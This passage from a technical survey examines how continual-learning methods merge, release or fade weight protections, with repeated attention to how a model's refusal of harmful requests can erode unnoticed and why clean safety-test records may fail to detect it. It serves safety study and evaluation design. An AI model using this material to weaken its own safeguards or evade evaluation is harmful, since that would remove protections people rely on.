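The router chooses an adapter for each input. Merging lowered performance by about four points when four tasks shared the adapter and by more than eleven when fifteen did. The combined system performs best, but it keeps every separate adapter and so saves no storage compared with O-LoRA. In further tests with equally calibrated scores and an accurate router, adding the merged adapter improved performance by only 0.1 points on one four-task sequence and 0.8 on a fifteen-task one.

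Liu and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed when the merged adapter kept fewer directions. On one four-task sequence, accuracy was 76.7% at rank 8, 75.9% at rank 4, 72.1% at rank 2 and 66.8% at rank 1. Half of the directions were nearly redundant, since removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Most of the loss came from reducing the rank below 4.

### Sharing directions deliberately

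If related tasks benefit from the same directions, a protection that blocks those directions also blocks useful learning. In O-LoRA, Liu and colleagues measured the share of each new adapter's energy that fell within the input directions of earlier adapters. The share was between 5.0% and 5.6% without O-LoRA's penalty and about 0.5% with it. Removing the penalty also raised accuracy on the next task, measured before any training on it, from 43.7% to 49.5%.

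The gain is large for so small an overlap. The adapters had rank 10 in layers 1,024 wide, so random updates would have put 1% to 3% of their energy in the earlier directions. The comparison used one task order and one random seed, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. If other adapters overlap as little as these, merging only what they share would free few directions.

*Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoDA, which chooses shared and separate directions by energy. LoDA stores a running sum of XᵀX for past inputs, where each row of X is one input. To find the shared subspace, it adds the new task's XᵀX to this sum and takes the leading directions of the total. These directions have the most combined energy in old and new tasks, so the result is the importance-weighted merge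 without truncating each task first.

For the isolated subspace, LoDA uses the directions where the new task has the most energy relative to the old tasks. The usual alternative is to use directions that old inputs barely use. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs split into ten tasks, He and colleagues found that those directions held about as small a share of the new task's energy as of the old tasks' energy. The directions were safe to change but of little use to the new task, much as *BISECT* argues.

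Suppose one direction has energy 4 in the new task and 1 in the old tasks, while a second has 0.01 in both. A search for directions with low energy in the old tasks picks the second. LoDA picks the first because its ratio of new-task to old-task energy is 4, compared with 1 for the second. But the ratio ignores how large the energies are. A third direction with energies of 0.001 and 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, so it would rank above both even though the new task could hardly learn through it.

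LoDA then fixes the adapter's input directions and trains only its output side. He et al. show that, for a small training step, the change in an output is proportional to the input's energy along the chosen directions. The shared subspace contains the directions that carry the most energy across all tasks, so the shared update usually disturbs old outputs. LoDA corrects for this afterwards by rescaling the shared update to reduce the error across old and new tasks together. It adds the isolated update to the weights without correction.

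A protected subspace usually blocks updates along the directions old tasks use most, as in GPM. LoDA instead trains along those directions and relies on the correction to preserve old behaviour. The correction minimises a total over all tasks, so a rare behaviour could still get worse.

### Merging preference updates

The methods so far merge skills such as classifying text or images. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies merging to alignment, training a model on one set of human preferences after another. Its six datasets cover helpfulness, harmlessness, instruction following and truthfulness.

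After each dataset, LifeAlign uses an SVD to keep the directions that hold 90% of the energy in the adapter's update. It then flattens the result into a vector and finds the part that lies in the span of all earlier updates. It halves that part, leaves the rest unchanged, and adds the sum to the model's weights. It also stores the vector to compare with later updates, so its storage grows with every dataset.

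Halving the overlap reduces conflict between preferences but does not prevent it. If training on harmlessness moves the weights one unit in some direction, and later training on helpfulness would move them one unit back, LifeAlign applies half of that reversal. Two such updates would therefore cancel the original change. The rule also ignores the sign of the overlap, so it halves updates that would have strengthened refusal too.

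Li and colleagues tested the merging step on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using another language model to score the answers. All versions replayed some examples from earlier datasets. Over the sequence, the merging step reduced the average drop in scores on earlier datasets from 7.0 points to 0.01 and raised the average final score from 49.1 to 55.6. Adding LifeAlign's modified training loss raised the final score to 57.4, about the same as with joint training on all six datasets (57.0).

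These are good results for merging alignment updates, but replay contributed to them, and the full method did not prevent forgetting in Mistral-7B, whose scores on earlier datasets fell by 1.7 points. The averages combine harmlessness with instruction following and truthfulness, so better scores on one dataset could offset a loss of refusals on another. The 90% threshold could also drop changes that matter only for rare requests.

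## Releasing a protection and what happens to the behaviour afterwards

Unlike merging and compression, release means deliberately giving up a task's protection, so the trainer first needs to know which stored directions the remaining tasks still use.

### Which tasks depend on a stored direction

In a layer with three input directions, task 1's inputs might span e₁ and e₂, and task 2's inputs e₂ and e₃. GPM, the method of Saha and colleagues, keeps one list of vectors without repeats, so it would store e₁ and e₂ after task 1 and add only e₃ after task 2. A log of which task added each vector would list e₂ under task 1 alone, although task 2 depends on it too.

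If the trainer retires task 1 by deleting its two vectors, a task 2 input such as 0.8e₂ + 0.6e₃ goes from no exposure to an exposure of 0.8, and 64% of its energy loses protection. Retiring task 2 by deleting e₃ leaves task 1 protected, because task 1 never used e₃. In longer sequences too, the newest task is the safest to retire, because its new vectors are perpendicular to the basis that protects earlier tasks. Retiring the oldest task is the most dangerous, because every later task may rely on its vectors. In the third convolutional layer of the CIFAR-100 network, task 1 added 197 vectors and task 10 added only 26, so most of task 10's protection probably came from earlier tasks' vectors.

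One repair is to recompute the basis from the remaining tasks. The trainer runs task 2's calibration set through the network, takes a new SVD and recovers e₂ and e₃. This requires calibration examples for every remaining task, but GPM keeps no raw data. Alternatively, the trainer can store each task's directions and singular values separately from the start, then rebuild the joint basis without the retired task. In the example, this means storing four vectors instead of three.

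The other repair is to record every task that depends on each direction:

| Direction | Tasks that depend on it | After task 1 retires |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | None, so release it |
| e₂ | 1 and 2 | 2, so keep it |
| e₃ | 2 | 2, so keep it |

GPM already computes the energy of a new task's activations along each stored vector, so the trainer only has to save those values. Real activations have some energy along almost every direction, so the trainer also needs a cutoff for what counts as dependence, which should apply to the total energy across all released directions. Releasing fifty directions that each carry 0.2% of task 2's energy would expose 10% of it, even though each direction looks negligible on its own.

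The dependency record can protect more directions than necessary. Suppose task 2 uses only the diagonal between e₁ and e₂ in the plane they span. The record marks both vectors as needed and frees nothing, whereas recomputing the basis would keep the diagonal and free the direction perpendicular to it. Recomputing recovers more capacity but, unlike the record, requires old data.

Scaled Gradient Projection caps each direction's accumulated importance at 1. Once a direction reaches that cap, its accumulated importance no longer shows how much protection should remain after one task is removed.

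### Deletion and oldest-first fading

Deleting a vector from the protected basis removes the protection at once, so the next gradient keeps its full component along that direction. Methods that use a penalty instead of projection can release more gradually. In *A Conceptual Framework for Lifelong Learning*, Ling and Bohn (2019) give every weight a consolidation value that multiplies the penalty for changing it. A very large value freezes the weight and zero frees it, so a trainer can release a weight by lowering its value. They propose this as a way to forget unimportant tasks when a network runs out of room, but present no experiments.

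Li and Zeng (2023), in *Complementary Learning Subnetworks for Parameter-Efficient Class-Incremental Learning*, tested releasing the protection on whole tasks. For each finished task, their image classifier stores a matrix of the final-layer weights that suited it. When a new task arrives, the method solves for weights that fit the new data while staying close to every stored matrix. Each old task has a coefficient that sets how strongly the new weights are kept close to its matrix. Li and Zeng release a task by reducing its coefficient to a minimum. They call the released tasks trivial, but select them only by age, oldest first.

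They report that releasing the first two of five tasks raised average accuracy from 91.1% to 96.7% on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and from 78.9% to 82.3% on CIFAR-100. The higher averages leave out the released tasks, so they compare different sets of tasks. Their detailed scores allow a fairer comparison, on the remaining tasks only:

| Sequence and released tasks | Remaining tasks, nothing released | Remaining tasks, after release | Gain (points) |
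|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, task 1 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 3.1 |
| FashionMNIST, tasks 1 and 2 | 96.2% | 96.7% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, task 1 | 79.3% | 80.3% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, tasks 1 and 2 | 80.1% | 82.3% | 2.2 |

On FashionMNIST, most of the reported improvement came from dropping task 2, which had scored only 78.0%, from the average. When Li and Zeng released task 1 alone, task 2 recovered to 90.7%, which accounts for the 3.1-point gain. Releasing task 2 alone on CIFAR-100 made no difference to the average of the others. The newest task, which release is supposed to help, gained between 1 and 2 points on FashionMNIST and about half a point on CIFAR-100 when task 1 was among those released. (The five FashionMNIST scores with nothing released average 93.0%, not the printed 91.1%, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

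Li and Zeng do not report accuracy on the released tasks, so we do not know how much the classifier forgot in exchange for these gains. Because they store a separate matrix for each task, they can release the oldest one without removing another task's protection, which GPM's shared list would not allow.

### Discounting old protections

Some methods let all old protections fade a little at a time. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher information on old tasks. The original version adds a new penalty for every task. Online EWC keeps one running importance for each weight and discounts it whenever a task ends:

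F̄ₜ = γF̄ₜ₋₁ + Fₜ,

where Fₜ is the weight's importance for the latest task and γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a task's contribution halves about every seven tasks and falls to 12% after twenty.

Whether a weight stays protected depends on whether later tasks use it. If every task gives it an importance of 1, the running total settles at 10. If only one early task does, the total falls to 0.12 after twenty more tasks. The total for a weight used in refusal could decay like this if no later task contains harmful requests, even though no one decided to release the weight.

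A similar idea comes from signal processing. Recursive least squares fits a linear model to a stream of data, and Saha and colleagues note that Orthogonal Weight Modulation, an earlier projection method, uses it to update a projector at every training step. The algorithm keeps a running matrix of past inputs,

Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + xₜxₜᵀ,

where λ is the forgetting factor. The more energy S holds along a direction, the less a new input can change the model along it. With λ = 1 nothing fades, and directions gradually close, much as they do in GPM. With λ below 1, every direction fades at every step, whether or not new data arrive along it.

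Directional forgetting discounts only the part of S that the new input involves. One common version is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − (1 − λ) · Sₜ₋₁xₜxₜᵀSₜ₋₁ / (xₜᵀSₜ₋₁xₜ) + xₜxₜᵀ.

Suppose S holds an energy of 100 along each of two perpendicular directions, λ is 0.99, and all new inputs have length 1 and lie along the first direction:

| Rule and number of steps | Energy along the direction with new data | Energy along the direction without |
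|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Uniform forgetting, 100 steps | 100 | 37 |
| Uniform forgetting, 500 steps | 100 | 0.7 |
| Directional forgetting, 500 steps | 100 | 100 |

Directional forgetting protects a behaviour against disuse but not against new training that uses the same direction. It leaves the unused direction fully protected, whereas uniform forgetting releases it almost completely. This is a large advantage for a rare behaviour such as refusal. But under both rules, after 500 steps, over 99% of the energy along the first direction comes from new data. If those data were security reports that activate the refusal direction, the model would adapt to them, and little of the old evidence would remain to limit the change.

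### Active forgetting

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, address the problem that old knowledge can hinder new learning. In three sequences of Atari games, networks that had learned earlier games earned between 31% and 54% less reward on new ones than networks that started from random weights. AFEC, short for Active Forgetting with synaptic Expansion-Convergence, represents what the network has learned as a probability distribution over its weights and weakens that distribution by a forgetting factor β. At β = 0 the network keeps everything, and as β approaches 1 it discards everything. The trainer searches for the β that most helps the new task, without considering performance on old tasks.

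AFEC trains a temporary set of weights on the new task alone, without protection. It then trains the main network with two penalties, one for moving away from the old weights and one for moving away from the temporary ones. The second penalty's strength is proportional to β/(1 − β), so raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it nine times as strong.

A weight with an old value of 1 and a temporary value of 0 settles at 0.8 if its penalty is four times stronger for the old tasks than for the new one and no other force acts on it. If the new task's penalty is four times stronger, the weight settles at 0.2. Weights that matter mainly to old tasks therefore stay close to their old values. Weights that also matter to the new task change most, and these could include weights involved in refusal if the new data reward compliance.

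AFEC improved final accuracy over ordinary EWC on every image benchmark. On CIFAR-100 split at random into twenty tasks, accuracy was 72.3% with AFEC and 69.2% with EWC. When the tasks grouped similar classes together, it was 55.2% with AFEC and 51.7% with EWC. The two methods produced about the same amount of forgetting. One likely reason is that AFEC keeps the full penalty for the old weights and adds a competing one, so it never leaves an old task wholly unprotected. The results show that weakening a protection can help new learning with little extra forgetting of old tasks, but they don't cover what happens after a protection is removed completely.

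### Release by recomputing the protected set

A method can also release directions without an explicit release step. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Subspace Tuning, which takes the SVD of each weight matrix and blocks all changes that involve its strongest directions, usually the top 99%. Training can change only the weak directions that remain, about 41 in a layer 4,096 wide. An optional refresh step recomputes the SVD from the current weights every 100 or every 10 training steps and protects the new top 99%, which releases any direction that has dropped out of that group.

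Chavan and colleagues describe the protected directions as rotating over time. More specifically, under the projection formula, updates never change the protected part, so each protected direction remains a singular direction of the matrix with the same singular value. A refresh can therefore change the protected set only when training has made an open direction stronger than a protected one, and the two then swap places.

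Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10, 6, 1 and 0.5, and the method protects the top three directions. The new task raises the last value to 1.4. At the next refresh the top three values are 10, 6 and 1.4, so the new task's direction gains protection and the one with singular value 1 loses it. The method still protects three directions, so counting them would not show that it has released one. It also chooses directions by singular value alone, so refusal would lose its protection if it depended on the released direction.

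The paper acknowledges that refreshing mildly weakens protection of the original model. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a language model, the cost varied by subject. The table compares accuracy on the new subject with the change in average score on five general benchmarks, measured from the original model:

| New subject | Accuracy, no refresh | Accuracy, refresh every 10 steps | Change in older abilities, no refresh | Change in older abilities, refresh every 10 steps |
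|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 80.1% | 84.0% | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Finance | 73.0% | 75.3% | +1.3 | −5.3 |
| Pathology | 77.3% | 82.1% | −3.8 | −8.7 |
| Medicine | 72.4% | 76.6% | −2.1 | −9.8 |

(Another table in the paper gives −2.1 for science without refresh.)

On average, frequent refreshing gained about 4 points on the new subject and lost about 5 on older abilities. Subspace Tuning with refresh still protected these abilities far better than ordinary fine-tuning, which lost between 26 and 57 points. But the losses were uneven. After finance training, frequent refreshing lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 62.6% to 40.4% and left instruction following unchanged. After medical training, it lowered instruction following from 81.1% to 70.2%. None of the five benchmarks tests refusal.

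Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT), which *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) describes as Adaptive SVD, does much the same thing between tasks. At the start of every task, it takes a new SVD of the current weights and protects the strongest directions. Any direction that has dropped in the ranking since the previous task loses protection. Chavan and colleagues write that OSFT does not consider refreshing the protected subspace, but this is true only within a task.

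OSFT can also change how many directions it protects. It scores each layer's importance by how similar the layer's outputs are to its inputs, and protects more directions in layers with higher scores. If the protected share were 20% plus 60% times the score, a fall in the score from 1 to 0.8 would cut the share from 80% to 68%, releasing about 490 directions in a layer 4,096 wide. OSFT computes the score from examples of the most recent task only, so earlier behaviours don't directly affect it.

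OSFT's protection is also incomplete between SVDs. It removes only the part of a gradient that involves both a protected input direction and a protected output direction, so an update can still change how the layer responds to a protected input. It also projects the gradient before Adam rescales it. In a small test, Chavan and colleagues projected gradients in this order, using a stricter projection than OSFT's, and 69% of the weight change still fell in directions meant to be protected. At the next SVD, OSFT treats its altered weights as the ones to preserve.

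Nayak and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a varied sequence of tasks, then compared its answers to safety prompts with the original model's. The OSFT model's answers were better in 18% of cases, equal in 78% and worse in 4%. With ordinary sequential fine-tuning, which protects no subspace, answers were worse in only 2% of cases and equal in the other 98%. The tasks evidently did little to degrade safety even without protection, so the test cannot show that OSFT's protection preserved it. Some other abilities did suffer, and the score on grade-school mathematics fell from 26.1% to 7.7%.

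A trainer can detect these undeclared releases by saving the original basis and, after each recomputation, measuring how much of each original direction still lies in the protected subspace.

### Why the loss comes later

Because release leaves the weights unchanged, its effect on behaviour depends on what later tasks do to them. Suppose a developer releases a direction that the model uses for refusal. The margin in this example is the model's score for refusing a harmful request minus its score for answering it, so the model refuses while the margin is positive:

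| Event | Change in margin | Margin afterwards | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the direction | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Training on translation | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Training on customer service | −0.7 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Training on security reports | −1.5 | −0.2 | No |

The model passes a refusal test on the day the direction is released, but it would also pass if the direction had played no part in refusal. The developer could repeat the test after each of the next two tasks and still see only refusals. Recording the margin would give an earlier warning, because customer-service training had already reduced it by a third. When refusal fails, the developer may blame only the training on the security reports, although that training might have done no harm if the direction had still been protected.

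The size of the loss depends on which tasks come next. Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on finance, then pathology, then science, with no subspace protected. Finance training lowered the pathology score by 28 points and the science score by 18, while the two later stages together lowered the finance score by only 9. With self-distillation, in which the model rewrites its training answers in its own words before learning from them, science training lowered the finance score by 20 points, but finance training lowered the pathology score by only 5.6. A released behaviour could therefore persist through several unrelated tasks and then get much worse.

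A test of whether a protected direction can be released has to include further training. The developer can release the direction in a copy of the model, train the copy on data that produce large gradients along that direction, and then run the probe set. This only covers the kinds of data the developer thinks to try, so the developer should also run the probe set after every real task that follows the release.

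### Undoing a release

If no later task has changed the weights along a released direction, the trainer can reverse the release by adding the stored vector back to the basis. Once a later update has damaged the old behaviour, restoring the vector only protects the altered weights, so to recover the behaviour the trainer also needs a record of what the old weights did.

A full copy of the model from before the release brings the old behaviour back but discards everything the model has learned since. A smaller repair is possible if the trainer saved, for each released unit direction q, the layer's old response to it, W_old q. The trainer can then update the current weights W to

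W + (W_old q − Wq)qᵀ.

The layer now responds to q exactly as it did before, and its response to any input perpendicular to q is unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, storing q and W_old q takes 8,192 numbers, so storing both for 64 directions takes about 3% as much space as the whole matrix.

This repair also removes whatever later tasks learned along q, so accuracy on those tasks may fall. If the trainer released directions in several layers, all of those layers need the repair. Otherwise, the lower ones would pass changed inputs to the higher ones. Even then, the match is approximate if still-protected directions have drifted slightly below the energy threshold. Li and Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and Chavan and colleagues do not test whether their methods can bring back a released behaviour.

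If the stored vectors no longer match the model's activations, the trainer can run the calibration data through the current model and compute a new basis. But if the model has already stopped refusing, the new basis protects the activations of a model that complies. The trainer first has to restore refusal, either from saved weights or by retraining on harmful requests paired with the original refusals. Those refusals are therefore worth saving along with the prompts.

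What each method stores determines how easily a trainer can reverse the other kinds of release. Li and Zeng's classifier can recover a faded task if the task's matrix still exists, because raising the task's number again pulls the next solution back towards the old weights. Online EWC cannot recover a task this way because its penalty pulls towards the weights at the end of the latest task, which include any damage. Subspace Tuning overwrites its reference weights at every refresh, so returning to the original protection requires a copy of the original model.

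## Tests for declaring a protection obsolete

Recovering a behaviour that later training has damaged is difficult, so a trainer needs good grounds for retiring its protection. The usual ground is that the protection is obsolete, which can mean four things: people have stopped using the behaviour, the old knowledge no longer helps with future tasks, other protections already cover the behaviour, or someone has decided to withdraw it. A protection can be obsolete in one sense but not another. For example, last year's tax rules are a poor guide to this year's, but people who file late still need them.

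### Four senses and their tests

To find out whether anyone still uses a behaviour, the developer counts how often deployment inputs require it. Ling and Bohn suggest this criterion for deciding which tasks a full network may forget. The count requires logs from a representative period and a reliable way to recognise the relevant requests. A count of zero doesn't rule out continued use. If a million logged conversations contain no relevant request, the true rate could still be three per million, or 300 requests a month for a service with 100 million monthly conversations. Ling and Bohn also warn against forgetting a little-used task that supports later ones. For example, a model that no longer gets plain arithmetic questions may still need arithmetic to answer questions about mortgages.

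Another test is whether the old knowledge still helps with future tasks. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, count forgetting as an error only if the lost information would have helped to predict future data and cannot be recovered from the data that arrive in the meantime. To test this, a developer can train one copy of the model with the old knowledge and one without it on the same later tasks, then compare their errors. The comparison requires examples of those later tasks, or a good forecast of them, and it misleads when old conditions return unexpectedly. For example, a fraud detector might drop its knowledge of a scam that vanished two years ago, then have to relearn it when the scam returns.

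A shortage of capacity does not by itself make old knowledge less predictive. Kumar and colleagues studied a simple agent that tracks a drifting quantity and can hold only a limited amount of information. They proved that how much the agent can hold does not affect the best rate for replacing old estimates with new data.

To check whether other protections cover a behaviour, the trainer removes the behaviour's directions from the joint basis, except those that other tasks need, and measures the exposure of its calibration inputs. This again requires a separate basis for each task. If the exposure is zero, retirement is safe but frees no capacity. In the ten-direction layer, a third task whose inputs spanned only e₁ and e₂ would be redundant in this way. If two protections cover the same directions, each is redundant as long as the other remains, so a trainer who tests both and then retires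 both leaves the behaviour unprotected. The trainer has to retire one and run the test again before deciding whether to retire the other.

A safeguard outside the model can also make a protection look redundant. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and the model refuses 95% of those, so 0.05% get a harmful answer. If the model stopped refusing, the figure would rise twentyfold to 1%. Yet a test of the whole system with 200 harmful requests would find no failures about 13% of the time.

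Finally, a company may decide that it no longer wants the behaviour. For example, it might drop a rule that its assistant must not discuss competitors' products. The test is then whether someone with the authority to drop the behaviour has made a dated decision to do so, and whether a record links that behaviour to particular stored directions. The decision does not justify releasing directions that also support behaviour it does not cover, such as avoiding defamation.

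### When retained knowledge becomes a liability

Lanzillota and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for retiring knowledge, specifically knowledge that no longer helps with future tasks. Following Kumar and colleagues, they judge a learner by its average lifelong error, which is its expected error on the next example, averaged over its whole life. Unlike final accuracy, this measure includes the mistakes a model makes while learning, and it counts an old task only if examples of it appear again.

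Transfer efficiency compares two extremes. A joint learner trains on every task so far, replaying old examples from an unlimited store. An independent learner resets its weights at the start of each task and trains on that task alone. Both make the same number of updates with the same batch size. Transfer efficiency is the independent learner's average error on a task minus the joint learner's, so it is positive when past experience helps.

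Transfer efficiency depends on two things. Instability, I, is how much higher the joint learner's error on the current task is once both learners have finished improving. Transient error, δ, is how far a learner's error lies above its own final level, averaged over the task. Together they give

transfer efficiency = (δ_independent − δ_joint) − I.

Suppose the independent learner accumulates 300 units of excess error while it learns a task and the joint learner only 60, but the joint learner settles at an error 0.04 higher. Over a 3,000-step task, the joint learner's head start of 240 units averages 0.08 per step, so transfer efficiency is +0.04. Over 12,000 steps, the head start averages only 0.02 per step, and transfer efficiency is −0.02. The two learners break even at 240/0.04, or 6,000 steps, which Lanzillota and colleagues call the critical task duration. Beyond it, the joint learner's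 compromises for old tasks add more error than its head start avoids. If instability is zero or negative, no such point exists.

The duration in this formula is the length of each new task, not the age of the old knowledge, so a trainer cannot use it to decide when a protection should expire.

Their experiments used three sequences of tasks. The scores are averages over the whole of training:

| Sequence | Independent learner | Joint learner | Transfer efficiency (points) |
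|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from ten successive years (CLEAR) | 46.5% | 68.1% | +21.6 |
| Cars, aircraft, textures, food and pets (MD5) | 47.0% | 43.0% | −4.0 |
| Ten simulated robot-arm tasks (MT10) | 51.4% | 27.4% | −24.0 |

Past experience helped greatly when the images changed gradually and hurt when the tasks had little in common. On the photographs, quadrupling the length of each task to 12,000 steps cut the joint learner's advantage to about 9 points. Measured instability there was close to zero, so the theory predicts that the advantage will keep shrinking but never reverse. On the other two sequences, joint training was already harmful at the shortest duration tested. Past experience therefore did not go from helpful to harmful as tasks grew longer in any of the three sequences, though it did in simulations with simple linear models.

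Applying the theory requires measuring instability, and the estimate depends on the method. The direct method is to train both learners until they stop improving. Stopping too early makes old knowledge look more useful than it is, because the independent learner has not caught up. On the photographs, the estimate was −0.066 after 3,000 steps per task and −0.0006 after 12,000.

A cross-task test, which runs a model trained on one task on the others, takes less compute. Lanzillota and colleagues tried both measures on altered versions of CIFAR-10, another image collection. When they scrambled the pixels of the whole image, the direct measure gave 0.001 and the cross-task test gave 0.30. When they gave half the training images wrong labels, the direct measure gave 0.137 and the cross-task test gave 0.008. The two measures give the same ordering within each kind of alteration but opposite orderings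 between these two cases, although Lanzillota and colleagues write that the measures agree on the ordering. The cross-task test could therefore lead a developer to retire the wrong protection.

Transfer also depends on direction. In tests on pairs of robot tasks, closing a drawer improved when trained alongside almost any other task, while pushing an object got worse with most of them. Often one task in a pair improved and the other got worse. So a developer who finds that translation training does not help with coding still doesn't know whether coding training helps with translation.

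It is unclear how well these results carry over to protected subspaces. Lanzillota and colleagues argue that most methods against forgetting approximate joint training, in which the learner divides its examples among all tasks so far. Projection limits learning differently, because the learner trains only on the new task but cannot update its weights along the protected directions. They leave tests of practical continual-learning methods to future work, so nobody yet knows the critical task duration for a method such as GPM. A trainer could estimate it by running the same tasks with and without projection and recording the error throughout.

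### Keeping only recent tasks

Lanzillota and colleagues also propose a compromise, the Window algorithm, which trains on the W most recent tasks and carries the weights forward from one task to the next. Increasing W includes more outdated material, but it also makes the learner's target shift less at each change of task, which leaves less to relearn.

For simple quadratic losses, the best window width (the number of recent tasks the learner keeps) provably depends on how the tasks change. If the tasks vary within fixed limits, the learner should keep them all. If they move steadily in one direction, it should keep only the current one. If they wander at random, the best width lies in between. In simulations of random drift, the best width was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten, 2 when it lasted a hundred and 1 when it lasted a thousand. At these widths, the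 Window learner did at least as well as keeping every task or keeping only the current one. However, calculating the widths required knowing the properties of the drift, and a fixed window stops being the best choice if the pattern of change shifts.

A window retires the oldest protections first. If a developer trained refusal as the first task and used a window of 17 tasks, refusal would lose its protection at the start of the eighteenth task, however much depended on it.

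Lanzillota and colleagues limit their claims to evaluation by performance. They write that full retention rightly remains the standard where memory matters for other reasons, and they accept that goals such as robustness, fairness or good worst-case performance may favour different choices. Their proof shows that full retention is not always best, but it does not show that full retention does harm.

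This limit matters for safeguards because average lifelong error weights each behaviour by how often inputs call for it. Suppose retiring a refusal protection lowers the average error on ordinary requests by 0.001, but the model then answers every harmful request, which is one request in 100,000. Retirement improves the average unless each harmful answer counts as at least 100 times as bad as an ordinary mistake.

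### Disuse and the value of a safeguard

Disuse is reasonable evidence that a task protection is obsolete, because a skill that nobody uses, directly or indirectly, brings no benefit. But a safeguard's value is the chance that someone will need it multiplied by the harm it averts. Suppose people use a model 10,000 times a month to convert an old file format, and each use is worth 5 cents. That skill is worth $500 a month. If the model's refusal to help sabotage a power grid matters in one month out of 1,000 and then averts $50 million of damage, it is worth $50,000 a month on average, even though it may not appear in the logs for decades.

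The same calculation can favour retirement. If the refusal were needed in only one month out of a million, it would be worth $50 a month, less than the file converter. The chance that a behaviour will be needed is usually the hardest number to estimate, and a short log contains little information about it. The expected cost of retiring the protection is also lower than the behaviour's full value, because later training may never damage the behaviour.

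Another problem with logs is that they record demand while the safeguard is working. People the model refuses may give up or turn to another system. Suppose attempts fell from 1,000 in the first month to 5 a month two years later. If interest in the misuse has faded, retiring the protection would do little harm. But if people stopped because they expected a refusal, the attempts could return once word spread that the model now complies.

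A developer can look for signs of deterrence by comparing attempts before and after the safeguard was introduced, or on similar models with and without it. These comparisons are rough because different models attract different users. A temporary rise in attempts after each model release would also suggest that people are checking whether the refusal still holds.

The developer should count attempted misuse as well as successful misuse, because a safeguard that stops 1,000 attempts a month has the same incident-free record as one that faces none. Attempts should be counted before any filter removes them. Otherwise they will be missing from the model's logs, and the refusal will look unused.

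Better evidence that a safeguard is obsolete would be that the hazard itself is gone. For example, a model might refuse to help people exploit a flaw in a payment system. Once the operator has switched that system off everywhere, the refusal no longer prevents any harm, no matter how often people still ask.

### How many clean trials are enough

Whatever the reason for retirement, the developer will usually want to show that the model still behaves acceptably afterwards. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that 95% confidence still allows is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

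p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The approximation is known as the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The rows for 520 and 2,100 trials come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), where 2,100 is the size of the largest test suite reviewed. The paper also calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would get through a 313-prompt benchmark without a failure 73% of the time.

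For the last row, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the number of trials needed to support a chosen failure rate. Showing that the rate is below ε at 95% confidence requires log(0.05)/log(1 − ε) trials with no failures, or about 30,000 if ε is one in 10,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. With 200 trials, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

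The failure rate may still have risen if tests find no failures before or after release. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when no failures are observed, the lower limit on the failure rate is zero. With 200 clean trials each time, the rate could have risen from zero to 1% undetected.

The arithmetic also holds only if the trials are independent. A tester might reach 30,000 trials by collecting 100 answers to each of 300 prompts. Even if no prompt produced a failure, about 1% of new prompts could still produce one, because the tester tried only 300 prompts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined results published by AI developers, makes a similar point about repeated attempts at one task. It adds that a reported 0% may not mean exactly zero failures if the developer does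 not give the number of trials or explain the rounding.

Combining results across hazards can hide a high failure rate on one of them. If 30,000 trials without a failure are split equally among 20 hazards, each hazard gets 1,500, and its failure rate could still be as high as 0.2%. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 for each hazard would take 600,000 trials. Software can generate and grade that many answers, but finding 30,000 realistic and distinct requests about one rare hazard is much harder. A grader that wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful would also report about 30 false failures in 30,000 trials, and people would have to check them.

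Even with a well-supported failure rate, estimating the expected harm requires knowing how much harm each failure would do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) finds that a record without failures bounds the risk from a series of actions only when combined with a model of the harm failures cause. If a service receives a million harmful requests a month, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 100 harmful answers. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude jokes but not if they are instructions for making a weapon.

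### Trial release

The loss may appear only with later training, so the developer needs to judge a release on a copy of the model that has trained further. In a trial release, the developer does this as a controlled comparison before changing the real basis.

The developer makes two copies of the model, keeps the protection in one and removes it from the other. Both copies train on the same data in the same order. The data should include the tasks planned next and data chosen to stress-test the released directions. Afterwards, the developer runs the same probe set on both copies and measures how well each learned the new tasks. Without the protected copy, the developer could not tell damage caused by removing the protection from damage the new training would have caused anyway.

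Suppose the results for a refusal protection look like this:

| | Protection kept | Protection released |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the new tasks | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Harmful answers to 3,000 probe requests | 6 | 12 |
| Average refusal margin | 2.0 | 1.5 |

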